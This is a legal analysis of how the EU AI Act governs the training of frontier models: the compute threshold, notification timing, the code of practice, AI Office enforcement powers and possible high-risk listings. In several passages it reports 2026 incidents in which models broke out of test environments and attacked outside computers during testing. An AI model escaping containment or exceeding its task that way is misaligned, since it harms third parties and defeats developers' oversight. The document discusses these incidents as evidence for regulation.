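The parts of the Act that apply most directly to training are the duties of developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". These duties are separate from conformity assessment, and on the Commission's reading they begin with a model's first large training run. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that contain the model. The impact can be due to the model's reach or to the harm it could do to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the Commission's examples, which include cyberattacks, the manipulation of people,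 threats to fundamental rights, loss of control over a model, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

### Which models pose systemic risk

Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission makes that decision using criteria in Annex XIII, such as the model's size, training data and level of autonomy. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such a decision by sending the Commission an alert.

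The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplications) to train it. This presumption is useful because a developer can work out the number before training, when nobody can yet measure the model's capabilities.

A provider can contest the presumption under Article 52(2) by showing that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider. The provider can argue that its model will not be among the most advanced, for instance by forecasting its benchmark results. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers that any model needing safeguards against systemic risk poses such a risk. The duties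 continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that this classification is binary and so abandons proportionality, the principle of matching duties to the size of the risk. He is right about the statute, since a developer just above the threshold owes the same duties as one far above it. There is more gradation in practice, because the code of practice that most of these developers have signed ties the depth of the assessment to the risk.

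### The threshold in numbers

Developers often estimate the computation needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to calculate the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

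Take a developer that plans a model with 400 billion parameters and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The training run uses 3.6 times the threshold of 10^25 operations. It passes the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, or 28 per cent of the way through. If the run takes 90 days at a steady speed, that is day 25. But the developer chose the size of the model and the amount of text before the run started, so it already knew the run would pass the threshold.

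The amended Article 52(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Recital 112 explains that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total training compute before they start the large run. The two-week period begins if that estimate is above the threshold.

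A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting, because the threshold applies to cumulative computation. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations. If later training, perhaps to improve the model's reasoning, adds more than 10^24 operations, the model enters the class and the developer has to notify the Commission.

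The notification can be very short. The developer in the first example would report 3.6 × 10^25 operations and explain how it arrived at the figure. Unless it wants to contest the classification, it doesn't have to say what the model will be able to do or what could go wrong. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission's permission or impose a waiting period, so the developer can start training before the Commission has replied or even received the notification. A developer that finished its estimate the day before training began and took the full two weeks would notify the Commission on about day 13 of training, though it might have to explain why this counted as "without delay".

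If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, the Commission can designate the model as one and fine the provider. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets.

### From the first large run onwards

Article 55(1) sets four duties for the providers of these models:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
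- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay;
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The second duty expressly includes training. According to Springlex's *Article 55*, it covers risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the models. Some risks arise well before release. For example, thieves could steal an unfinished model's parameters, or a model under test could attack computers outside the developer's control.

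Recitals 114 and 115 extend the assessment of risks and the cybersecurity measures to the model's entire life cycle, a term the Act doesn't define. The European Commission considers that the life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general capabilities. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same life cycle. Any smaller experimental runs before the large run fall outside it, as does most of the work of collecting and filtering the data for the large run. The provider must still describe those data in its documentation, but its continuous duty to assess risks starts only once they are ready for use.

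*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the general duties of Article 55 into detailed commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the expert groups that wrote its safety and security chapter, which applies only to the few companies that provide models with systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed the code. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports.

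Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

For a signatory, the Act and the code together produce the following timetable.

| Moment | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Before the large pre-training run | Estimate the training computation |
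| Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | Notify the Commission |
| Within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before release | Confirm a Safety and Security Framework, then give it to the AI Office within five business days |
| During training, at points the developer has chosen | Run lighter evaluations |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment and write a Model Report for the AI Office |
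| After release | Monitor the model, report serious incidents and review the Framework at least once a year |

The Framework is the developer's plan for managing systemic risk. It describes the developer's risk levels, the safeguards each level needs, who is responsible for what, and when the developer expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. Established developers will usually have a Framework already. A new developer that notified the Commission on day 13 of the 90-day run could wait until day 41 to confirm its first Framework, when training would be almost half finished.

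Under the code, the developer chooses "trigger points" for evaluations during training and justifies them in its Framework. It might test the model each time the computation used in training doubles, at the end of each stage of training, or before it gives access to more staff. These tests can be automated and need not meet the code's full standard for evaluations, but the developer must investigate further if the results are worrying.

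Measure 4.2 is the code's most far-reaching rule on training. Signatories may proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory has to add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. On a plain reading, a signatory that found unacceptable risks in a half-trained model would have to pause training until it had dealt with them.

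However, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The code requires measurable risk levels for the main dangers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and a safety margin, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk. Carey objects that the Act leaves private companies to decide what systemic risk means, and Measure 4.2 is a good example of this. The AI Office can read and challenge the developer's reasons, but it has no official limit to compare them with.

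In the Model Report, the developer must also describe the training method and data, explain why it decided to proceed, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must report how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Samwald and colleagues list filtering the training data as one possible safeguard and checking the data for signs of tampering as one way to gather information. Both are examples, so a developer can choose other methods.

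The security measures also apply during training, although a developer may strengthen them in stages as the model becomes more capable. They apply until the developer securely deletes the parameters or publishes them for download.

The code also has a counterpart to the quality management system that providers of high-risk systems need. Under Commitment 8, a developer must assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives a detailed checklist for doing this and compares the rules with practice in other safety-critical industries.

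### How the duties fit with the exclusion of development

Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to development before release, yet the Commission expects a notification at about the time training starts and risk assessments from then on. The Commission doesn't mention the exclusion in its paragraphs on the life cycle and on notification. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, starts instead from the view that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, not those still in development.

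A developer could try to reconcile the provisions by arguing that "development" in Article 55 means further work on a model it has already released. On that reading, it would have to notify the Commission if later training was going to push a released model over the threshold, but not while it was training a new one. This respects the exclusion but doesn't fit recital 112, where the legislators refer to the planning and allocation of computing resources *before* training, evidently with the first large run in mind.

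The Commission could argue instead that the specific rules in Articles 52 and 55 override the general exclusion in Article 2(8), since courts often prefer a specific rule to a general one. But Article 2(8) defines what the whole Act applies to, and it makes no exception for large models. The legislators could easily have added one, as they did for testing in real-world conditions.

A better solution is to treat the duties as conditional on release. A developer that never releases a model, or a system containing it, in the EU has no duties for the training. If it does release the model, the Commission can ask whether it gave notice on time and managed the risks during training, and can fine it if it did not. This gives Article 52 effect while respecting the exclusion, and it matches the best reading of Article 2(8) for high-risk systems. Any developer that intends to sell in the EU would have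 to comply from the start, because it can't meet a notification deadline that has already passed.

Under this solution, the Commission would learn about some dangerous models too late, or never. The Commission itself seems to want more. It states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that providers must notify it when they know they are *developing* one of the most advanced models. No court has yet ruled on the question.

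Release can also include use inside the company. In its earlier questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explicitly said that the exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It begins with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and can use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

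Under Article 91, the Commission can request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and the provider must answer. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the Office may do this when the information it has gathered is insufficient. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Commission can obtain access to the model for the evaluation.

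Article 93 then lists what the Commission may request of a provider. It can ask the provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties that apply to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
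- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item leaves out Article 55. The Commission must evaluate a model before requesting specific safeguards against a systemic risk. It can request a withdrawal or recall without an evaluation, but it must show that the measure is necessary and appropriate.

Article 101 backs these requests with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider risks a fine if it breaches its duties, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93.

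The AI Office first used its formal powers in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent the first requests on 24 August. The note on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". According to the Mondaq note, companies may decline to answer a simple request about AI systems, but Article 91 does not give model providers that choice.

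The note describes two sets of requests. One went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Borak and Arab48 report "more than 30" companies without separating the two sets, so it is unclear how many had to answer questions about safety. The second set did cover training, but for reasons of transparency and copyright.

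The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise, says that models had broken out of their test environments in some of these incidents. The incidents are good evidence for the wording of Article 55, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, and a check only at release would come too late to prevent that.

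On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models. In October it was still reviewing the companies' replies, and Arab48 points out that a request does not establish a breach. No fine or recall appears to have followed by the start of December.

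How much the AI Office can examine is uncertain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has since set up a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The channel may matter most for training, since few people outside a company can see what happens during a run.

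### Could the AI Office stop a training run?

No provision expressly allows the AI Office to stop a training run. The strongest measures in Article 93 are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and all three concern its availability on the market. A developer could therefore withdraw a model from the EU market and continue training it.

The Commission's best argument would rest on its power to request mitigation measures. Article 93 does not define these measures, and Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks including those from development. If an evaluation showed that a model was attacking outside computers during training, pausing training would be an obvious way to mitigate that risk. The Commission could add that the code's signatories already accepted in Measure 4.2 that development should not proceed while the risks are unacceptable.

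However, the legislators listed the most severe measures separately and didn't include an end to training. It would be surprising if they had meant a general phrase about mitigation to cover such a drastic power. The Commission would also need to evaluate the model first, and the developer of an unreleased model would argue that the Act doesn't yet apply to it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Whether it can evaluate a model still in training depends on the same dispute about the exclusion of development.

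The argument for a pause is therefore much stronger when a provider is further training a model that is already on the market. The Act then clearly applies, and the Commission treats all the later training as part of the same model's life cycle. If the Commission demanded a pause in training a new model that nobody outside the company has used, it would probably lose in court.

The developer could also agree to a pause. Under Article 93(3), if a provider in a structured dialogue with the AI Office offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding. A developer under pressure might, for example, offer to suspend a training run until it had improved its security. This is the clearest way the Act could lead to a binding pause, but it depends on the developer's consent.

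The Commission has no power to stop training, but it has some influence over it. A developer that expects to lose access to the EU market has less reason to finish an expensive model, and a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be large for any of the companies involved. That influence is weak if the developer wants the model mainly for its own research outside the EU.

### How this differs from conformity assessment

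Another article on Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that manufacturers could install in civilian or military machines. The engine may be dangerous before anyone knows which machine it will be used in. The two sets of rules therefore differ in what triggers them and in almost every later step.

| | Conformity assessment of a high-risk system | Duties for a model with systemic risk |
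|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system's intended purpose, or its role in a regulated product | The model's capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Timing | Before release, and again after a substantial modification | From the start of the large pre-training run, on the Commission's reading, and throughout the model's use |
| Assessor | The provider itself, or a notified body for some systems | The provider itself, sometimes with outside evaluators; the AI Office can check |
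| Evidence | Technical file, quality management system, data sets and tests | Notification, Framework, evaluations, Model Report and incident reports |
| Consequence of failure | No lawful release; retraining before a new application if a notified body rejects the training data | More safeguards before the developer proceeds; fines; restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The model rules start earlier, but they don't require outside approval at any stage. A developer sends its Framework and Model Report to the AI Office and can release the model without waiting for a decision. Most Annex III systems don't need outside approval either, because their providers assess themselves. The model rules are stricter than that self-assessment in one respect, because the AI Office receives a detailed report on the model without having to ask for it.

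Conformity assessment is stricter about data than the rules for frontier models, because a high-risk system can fail on the quality of its training data alone. The developer of a frontier model has to describe its data, but Article 55 does not make poor data a ground for refusing the model. If the data made the model dangerous, the developer could filter the data and retrain, or leave the model unchanged and add safeguards around it.

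Carey finds a gap between the Act's rules for models and its rules for high-risk systems. The Act recognises systemic risk in models, but a system that causes such harm may escape close supervision if its use is not on the high-risk lists. An agent that can break into computer networks is one example, because Annex III does not list hacking. The code partly fills the gap by requiring signatories to consider the software into which others may build their model, and to monitor the model inside their own products. But a software firm that builds its own agent on the model has not signed the code, and it may know little about the developer's tests.

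A developer that sells both a frontier model and a recruitment tool built on it will have to satisfy both sets of rules, and much of the evidence for one will be useless for the other. For example, tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons do not show whether it treats job applicants fairly.

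## Could frontier models be added to the high-risk lists?

Parliament and the Council could add frontier models to the high-risk lists by amending the Act. The Commission can't do this alone, because its power to extend Annex III covers only uses of AI systems within the eight areas the annex names. The Act's negotiators considered several ways to apply the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI before they settled on a separate chapter for models.

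### What the negotiators tried first

The AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In its position of December 2022, the Council proposed applying the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems that customers might use as high-risk systems or as components of them. The Commission would first have adapted the requirements. Providers would then have assessed their own systems under a shortened form of the procedure now in Annex VI, unless they had excluded all high-risk uses in good faith.

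The governments were worried about the supply chain, because a small firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's AI would have had to answer for a component it could neither inspect nor change. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note from the presidency to the member states' ambassadors, describes the aim of both institutions as a fairer division of responsibility among the companies involved.

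The MEPs Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the draft, at first proposed that only a system with a specific purpose could be high-risk. That would have excluded general-purpose AI altogether. Biometric Update's *Proposed AI Act amendments would add biometric data to ‘high-risk’ criteria* describes these amendments, which date from December 2022.

By February 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, the two MEPs had changed their minds. They proposed adding an entry to Annex III for systems that generate complex text, such as news articles, that readers could mistake for human work. The entry would not have applied if a person reviewed the text and somebody took legal or editorial responsibility for it. The MEPs were mainly concerned about large-scale disinformation. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, objected that the entry would make many harmless activities high-risk,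 while campaigners for stricter rules complained that it left out other kinds of general-purpose AI. Both objections had some force. Because the entry was based on what a system could generate and not on how people used the text, it could have covered a program that wrote descriptions of garden furniture but would have left out an image generator used for blackmail.

In April 2023, Tudorache and 11 other MEPs published an open letter asking for rules beyond the high-risk list for very powerful AI. According to UPI's *EU lawmakers call for tougher AI oversight* (2023), Tudorache called the Future of Life Institute's demand for a six-month pause in development "unnecessarily alarmist" but took it as another sign that the subject needed political attention.

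Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, added an Article 28b on "foundation models", its term for large models that can be adapted to many tasks. Their developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before and throughout development, use only data sets under suitable governance, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Much of this came from the high-risk rules, and Article 28b applied more explicitly to the making of a model than the Council's text did. But it did not require a conformity assessment or put foundation models in Annex III.

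The two institutions had to reconcile these positions in trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of a law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect their own AI companies. The Council presidency's compromise of 28 November reflected this pressure. It created a chapter for general-purpose models with what the presidency called "only very limited obligations" and relied on codes of practice to fill in the details.

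The same draft contained a separate article on general-purpose *systems*, which kept much of the Council's original idea. If deployers could use such a system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to list the high-risk uses in the instructions and comply with an adapted version of the requirements. The other rules for high-risk systems, including conformity assessment, would also have applied, with the necessary changes. Under a footnote, providers that wanted to exclude high-risk uses would have had to tell deployers about the limits and build in technical means of preventing those uses, such as making the system refuse certain prompts.

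| Date | Proposal | What it covered | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Council's position | General-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses | Yes, by the provider |
| February 2023 | Idea of the two lead MEPs | Systems that generate complex text without human review | Yes, as for other Annex III systems |
| June 2023 | Parliament's Article 28b | Foundation models | No |
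| November 2023 | Presidency's compromise | General-purpose models, and systems capable of a high-risk use | Only for the systems |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | General-purpose models | No |

In their political agreement of December 2023, the negotiators kept the chapter on models and dropped the article on general-purpose systems. A trace of that article seems to survive in Article 75(2), whose 2024 wording uses nearly the same test of direct use for a high-risk purpose. This would explain why Article 75(2) presupposes a class of systems that no other article defines. The footnote about technical means did not become law, and the Commission's draft guidelines on classification are more lenient, since they let a provider exclude high-risk uses by describing its product consistently.

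The final Act was stricter on models than the November draft. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's threshold. It required developers to notify the Commission only after a model had met the conditions, while the Act also requires them to do so once they know that it will. The draft's duty to assess systemic risks covered release and use, and the Act added "development". The two provisions that apply most directly to training therefore took their present form late in the negotiations, at about the time legislators dropped the idea of a conformity assessment for general-purpose AI.

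### Calls for reclassification in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, no proposal to list frontier models as high-risk appears to be formally before Parliament and the Council. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law, so a letter from MEPs or campaigners does not start the legislative procedure.

The Digital Omnibus was the most recent opportunity to add frontier models to the lists, because it reopened the Act's high-risk rules. The Council of the European Union (2026) reports that on 16 June 2026 Parliament adopted only the compromise text the institutions had already agreed. The final regulation kept the division between high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

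*General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, a post by AI Act Advisory Forum member abeldantas, comes closest to calling for reclassification. The forum is a group of about 180 outside organisations and experts that advises the Commission. The post argues that providers of general-purpose AI are trying to escape the high-risk class and should instead "classify as high-risk, and work with the Commission". It defends paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, under which an assistant marketed for everything is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. It also argues that the rules on high-risk uses and on systemic risk should be "applied in parallel rather than traded off".

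This proposal concerns how to apply the present law and would leave Annex III as it is. It would also affect assistants and other systems, although the post often calls them models. abeldantas goes too far in claiming that the chapter on general-purpose models covers only models that do not reach into high-risk uses. Nothing in Article 3(63) or Article 51 limits the chapter in this way, and a model stays under it whatever its customers build. The argument about safeguards is stronger, because developers already train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons, so they can hardly say that limiting a general-purpose product is impossible. High-risk uses may still be harder to block than the post suggests, because a request to compare two job applicants looks much like a request to compare two characters in a novel.

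Other recent demands are about enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to the EU's leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the letter. They ask the Commission to use all its existing powers over frontier models, up to removing them from the market, and to create ways to check what developers report about compute and evaluations. As Uuk reports it, they do not ask for a conformity assessment or a change to Annex III.

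Parliament passed a resolution on AI and democracy on 12 November 2026, by 405 votes to 133. The most ambitious demand reported in The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* is an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen supported slower AI development in her annual speech in September. She offered frontier developers talks on how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Neither report mentions the high-risk lists.

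When the European Commission last asked, many member states saw no need to amend Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing (*Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). They generally thought it was too early, since the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the guidelines on classification were not ready. But these answers are poor evidence of what governments would say now, because the meetings behind them took place in May and June 2025, more than a year before the hacking incidents that led the Commission to question frontier developers.

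One member state did raise a danger associated with frontier models, suggesting that the EU might ban AI systems meant for creating or spreading malware that threatens critical infrastructure, databases or fundamental rights. The European Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the risks sufficiently, but it marked the issue for further monitoring. Such a ban would have applied to few frontier models, because their developers do not intend them to produce malware.

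### What the Commission can add by itself

The Commission can amend Annex III through a delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law within limits the law sets. Parliament and the Council don't have to approve the act, but under Article 97 either can block it by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the annex. That power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes this.

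The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* reproduces the two conditions for adding or modifying a use:

- the AI systems are intended for use in one of the areas that Annex III already lists;
- they pose a risk to health and safety, or to fundamental rights, that is equal to or greater than the risk from the systems already on the list.

To judge the second condition, the Commission must consider 11 criteria. Several concern the system, including its intended purpose, how widely it is used, what data it processes and how far it acts without human control. Others concern whether harm has already occurred, how severe and widespread it could be, whether it can be reversed, and whether the people affected are vulnerable or unable to opt out. The Commission must also weigh the system's benefits and the protection that existing EU law provides.

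The European Commission considers that it has some discretion in applying these criteria, but that novelty and public concern are not enough. It must show a real risk comparable to that of the uses already on the list. According to Biometric Update, the criteria that the two lead MEPs proposed in December 2022 included the potential for misuse and functions of a system that go beyond its intended purpose. Article 7 as adopted doesn't list either, although both would be important in an argument about frontier models.

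The Commission may not yet be able to use this power. Article 7 belongs to the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed, and the Future of Life Institute gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the article applies to Annex III. The Commission could prepare an addition before then but probably couldn't adopt it. An earlier addition would have little practical effect anyway, because the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply before that date either.

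Article 7 doesn't allow the Commission to create a new area or extend an existing one. Article 112 covers those changes. It requires a yearly check of whether the list of uses needs amending, and a separate report on the areas themselves by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. These reports don't change the law, so if the Commission concluded in 2028 that Annex III needed a ninth area, it would have to propose legislation. It can also propose legislation before the report is due.

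### The Treaty's limit on delegation

The Commission could not bypass the limits in Article 7 by arguing that frontier AI has changed too much since 2024 for them to make sense. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, allows a law to delegate only the power to supplement or amend its non-essential elements, and requires the law to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation.

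In a 2012 judgment about surveillance at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that provisions are essential if adopting them requires political choices that belong to the legislature, such as weighing conflicting interests on the basis of several assessments. Choosing between a conformity assessment and a separate set of duties for general-purpose AI seems to be such a choice. Parliament and the governments disagreed about it for a year, and three large member states nearly prevented an agreement. If the Commission reversed the outcome in a delegated act, a government or a developer could ask the EU courts to annul the act and would very probably win.

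The Treaty would also limit how far legislators could widen the Commission's power. They could decide in the Act that models may be high-risk, set criteria and let the Commission update the list of such models. Article 51(3) is already similar, since it lets the Commission change the compute threshold for models with systemic risk. But legislators could hardly leave the Commission to decide whether models should undergo conformity assessment at all.

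### Why Annex I is no easier

Annex I lists product laws rather than uses, and the Commission has no delegated power to add a law to it. Parliament and the Council change the list by legislation, either in an amendment to the AI Act or in the final provisions of another law. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the legislators made the latest change, moving machinery to Section B, because applying the AI Act and the machinery law together might have led to overlaps.

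Adding frontier models to Annex I would need an EU product law on such models, and none exists. Even if legislators passed one, Article 6(1) would still make only AI systems high-risk, and only if the product law required a third-party assessment of the product. A law that required such an assessment for models would already do what supporters of reclassification want, so listing it in Annex I would add little.

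### A sample entry for frontier models as such

Suppose the Commission wanted to list the most capable models directly and drafted this addition to Annex III:

> Point 9: General-purpose AI models with systemic risk, as classified under Article 51.

The draft entry fails regardless of how dangerous the models are, because Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses of AI systems, and a model alone is not a system. It also creates a ninth area, which the Commission can't do, and it names no use. Moving it into an existing area wouldn't help, because a model alone has no intended purpose, so nobody can show that its provider intends it for that area.

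The comparison of risks is less settled. A frontier model may have a great many users, may act with little supervision as part of an agent, and could contribute to irreversible harm. The hacking incidents of 2026 would count as evidence of harm or of serious concern about it. Two other criteria weigh against adding frontier models. The first criterion is the intended purpose, which these models lack, and the last is the protection that EU law already gives, which includes the Act's own duties for models with systemic risk. The categories of harm also differ, since Article 7 refers to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas systemic risk also covers public security and society as a whole. The Commission might show that some frontier models pose as great a risk as a credit-scoring system, but the model's risk depends on thousands of possible uses, while a credit-scoring system has only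 one.

The Commission could try to fix the draft by listing "AI systems based on a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". This wording would solve the first problem, since a chat assistant is a system, but it would still not specify an area. The Commission might then rely on its own reading in paragraph 12 to argue that an assistant marketed for every purpose is intended for all eight areas.

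The Commission gains almost nothing by redrafting the entry, whether or not that argument is correct. If it is correct, the same assistant is already high-risk under the uses that Annex III lists. The entry would add only the remaining uses within those areas, such as booking meeting rooms for a personnel department, and the Commission could not show that these carry an equivalent risk. If the argument is wrong, the entry fails the first condition.

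### A sample entry for a use in critical infrastructure

The second draft starts from a gap in the present list. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. It adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An AI agent that a network operator uses only to look for security flaws and correct them is therefore probably not high-risk today, even if it can rewrite the software that controls a power grid. The Commission could add:

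> Point 2(b): AI systems based on a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk and intended to be used to find and repair security flaws in the control software of electricity, gas or water networks, without prior human approval of each repair.

This entry covers a system and names a use within an existing area, so it meets the first condition of Article 7. For the second, the Commission would have to compare the agent's risk with that of the safety components already listed. The agent acts without approval, and people who depend on the network can't opt out of a faulty repair that cuts off their electricity. Under Article 7, harmful effects on health or safety never count as easily reversible. The agent therefore seems at least as risky as a system that monitors water pressure.

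Some criteria count against the entry or matter little. The agent processes little personal data. Its benefits could be considerable, because attackers also have AI, and an operator that waits for human approval may repair a flaw too late. EU cybersecurity law already imposes duties on operators of essential services and makers of digital products, so the Commission would have to explain why those duties don't sufficiently reduce the risk.

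The Commission would also need evidence about this use. In the 2026 incidents, models attacked computers during tests, which shows that a capable agent can go beyond its task, but not how often an agent sold for repairing control software damages a network. Operators' reports and controlled tests on copies of their systems would be much better evidence.

The legislators gave the Commission the power to add a closely related use if its risk turns out to be comparable. A provider could object that recital 55 left cybersecurity components out on purpose, and that only the legislature can therefore add them. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the recital explains what "safety component" means in the existing entry, and the new entry doesn't use that term.

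Limiting the entry to models with systemic risk is legally possible but probably unwise. The danger comes from letting software change a control system without approval, and a smaller specialised model could cause the same damage. A provider could also avoid the entry by choosing a model just below the threshold. Removing the limit would make the entry easier to justify under Article 7, and the entry would still cover every frontier model built into such an agent. The Commission would also have to decide what happens to agents already on sale, because Article 7 contains no transition period.

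| Condition | Frontier models as such | Repair of control software |
|---|---|---|
| Covers an AI system | No | Yes |
| Intended for a use in an existing area | No | Yes |
| Risk at least equal to that of listed uses | Arguable | Probably, if the Commission has evidence |
| Leaves the essential choices to the legislature | No | Yes, most likely |
| Who can adopt it | Parliament and the Council | The Commission |

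The second entry would lead to a conformity assessment of the agent. A software firm that built the agent on a licensed model would have the usual limited access to the developer's training records. If the frontier developer sold the agent itself, it would have to show that its own training data suited the repair of control software. In either case, the developer could still license the same model for other purposes without an assessment.

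### Requiring an outside assessment

A new entry under point 2 would not by itself require anyone outside the company to examine the agent, because self-assessment is the rule outside biometrics. Article 75(1e) would not change that. However, Article 43(6) allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts that subject systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to all or part of the notified-body procedure in Annex VII.

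The Commission could extend Annex VII's rules on access to training data and on retraining to recruitment, education or credit scoring without new legislation. This power may matter more for training than the power to add uses to the high-risk list. The Commission could also require less, such as only an outside audit of the quality management system.

Article 43(6) requires the Commission, when making such a decision, to take into account how well self-assessment prevents or reduces the risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity and resources. Neither consideration currently supports a change. No provider has to complete a self-assessment under the Act before December 2027, so the Commission has no record from which to show that the procedure works badly. Of the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of fields for notified bodies covers only biometric ones, so the EU would first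 need assessors with expertise in other areas, such as control software for power grids.

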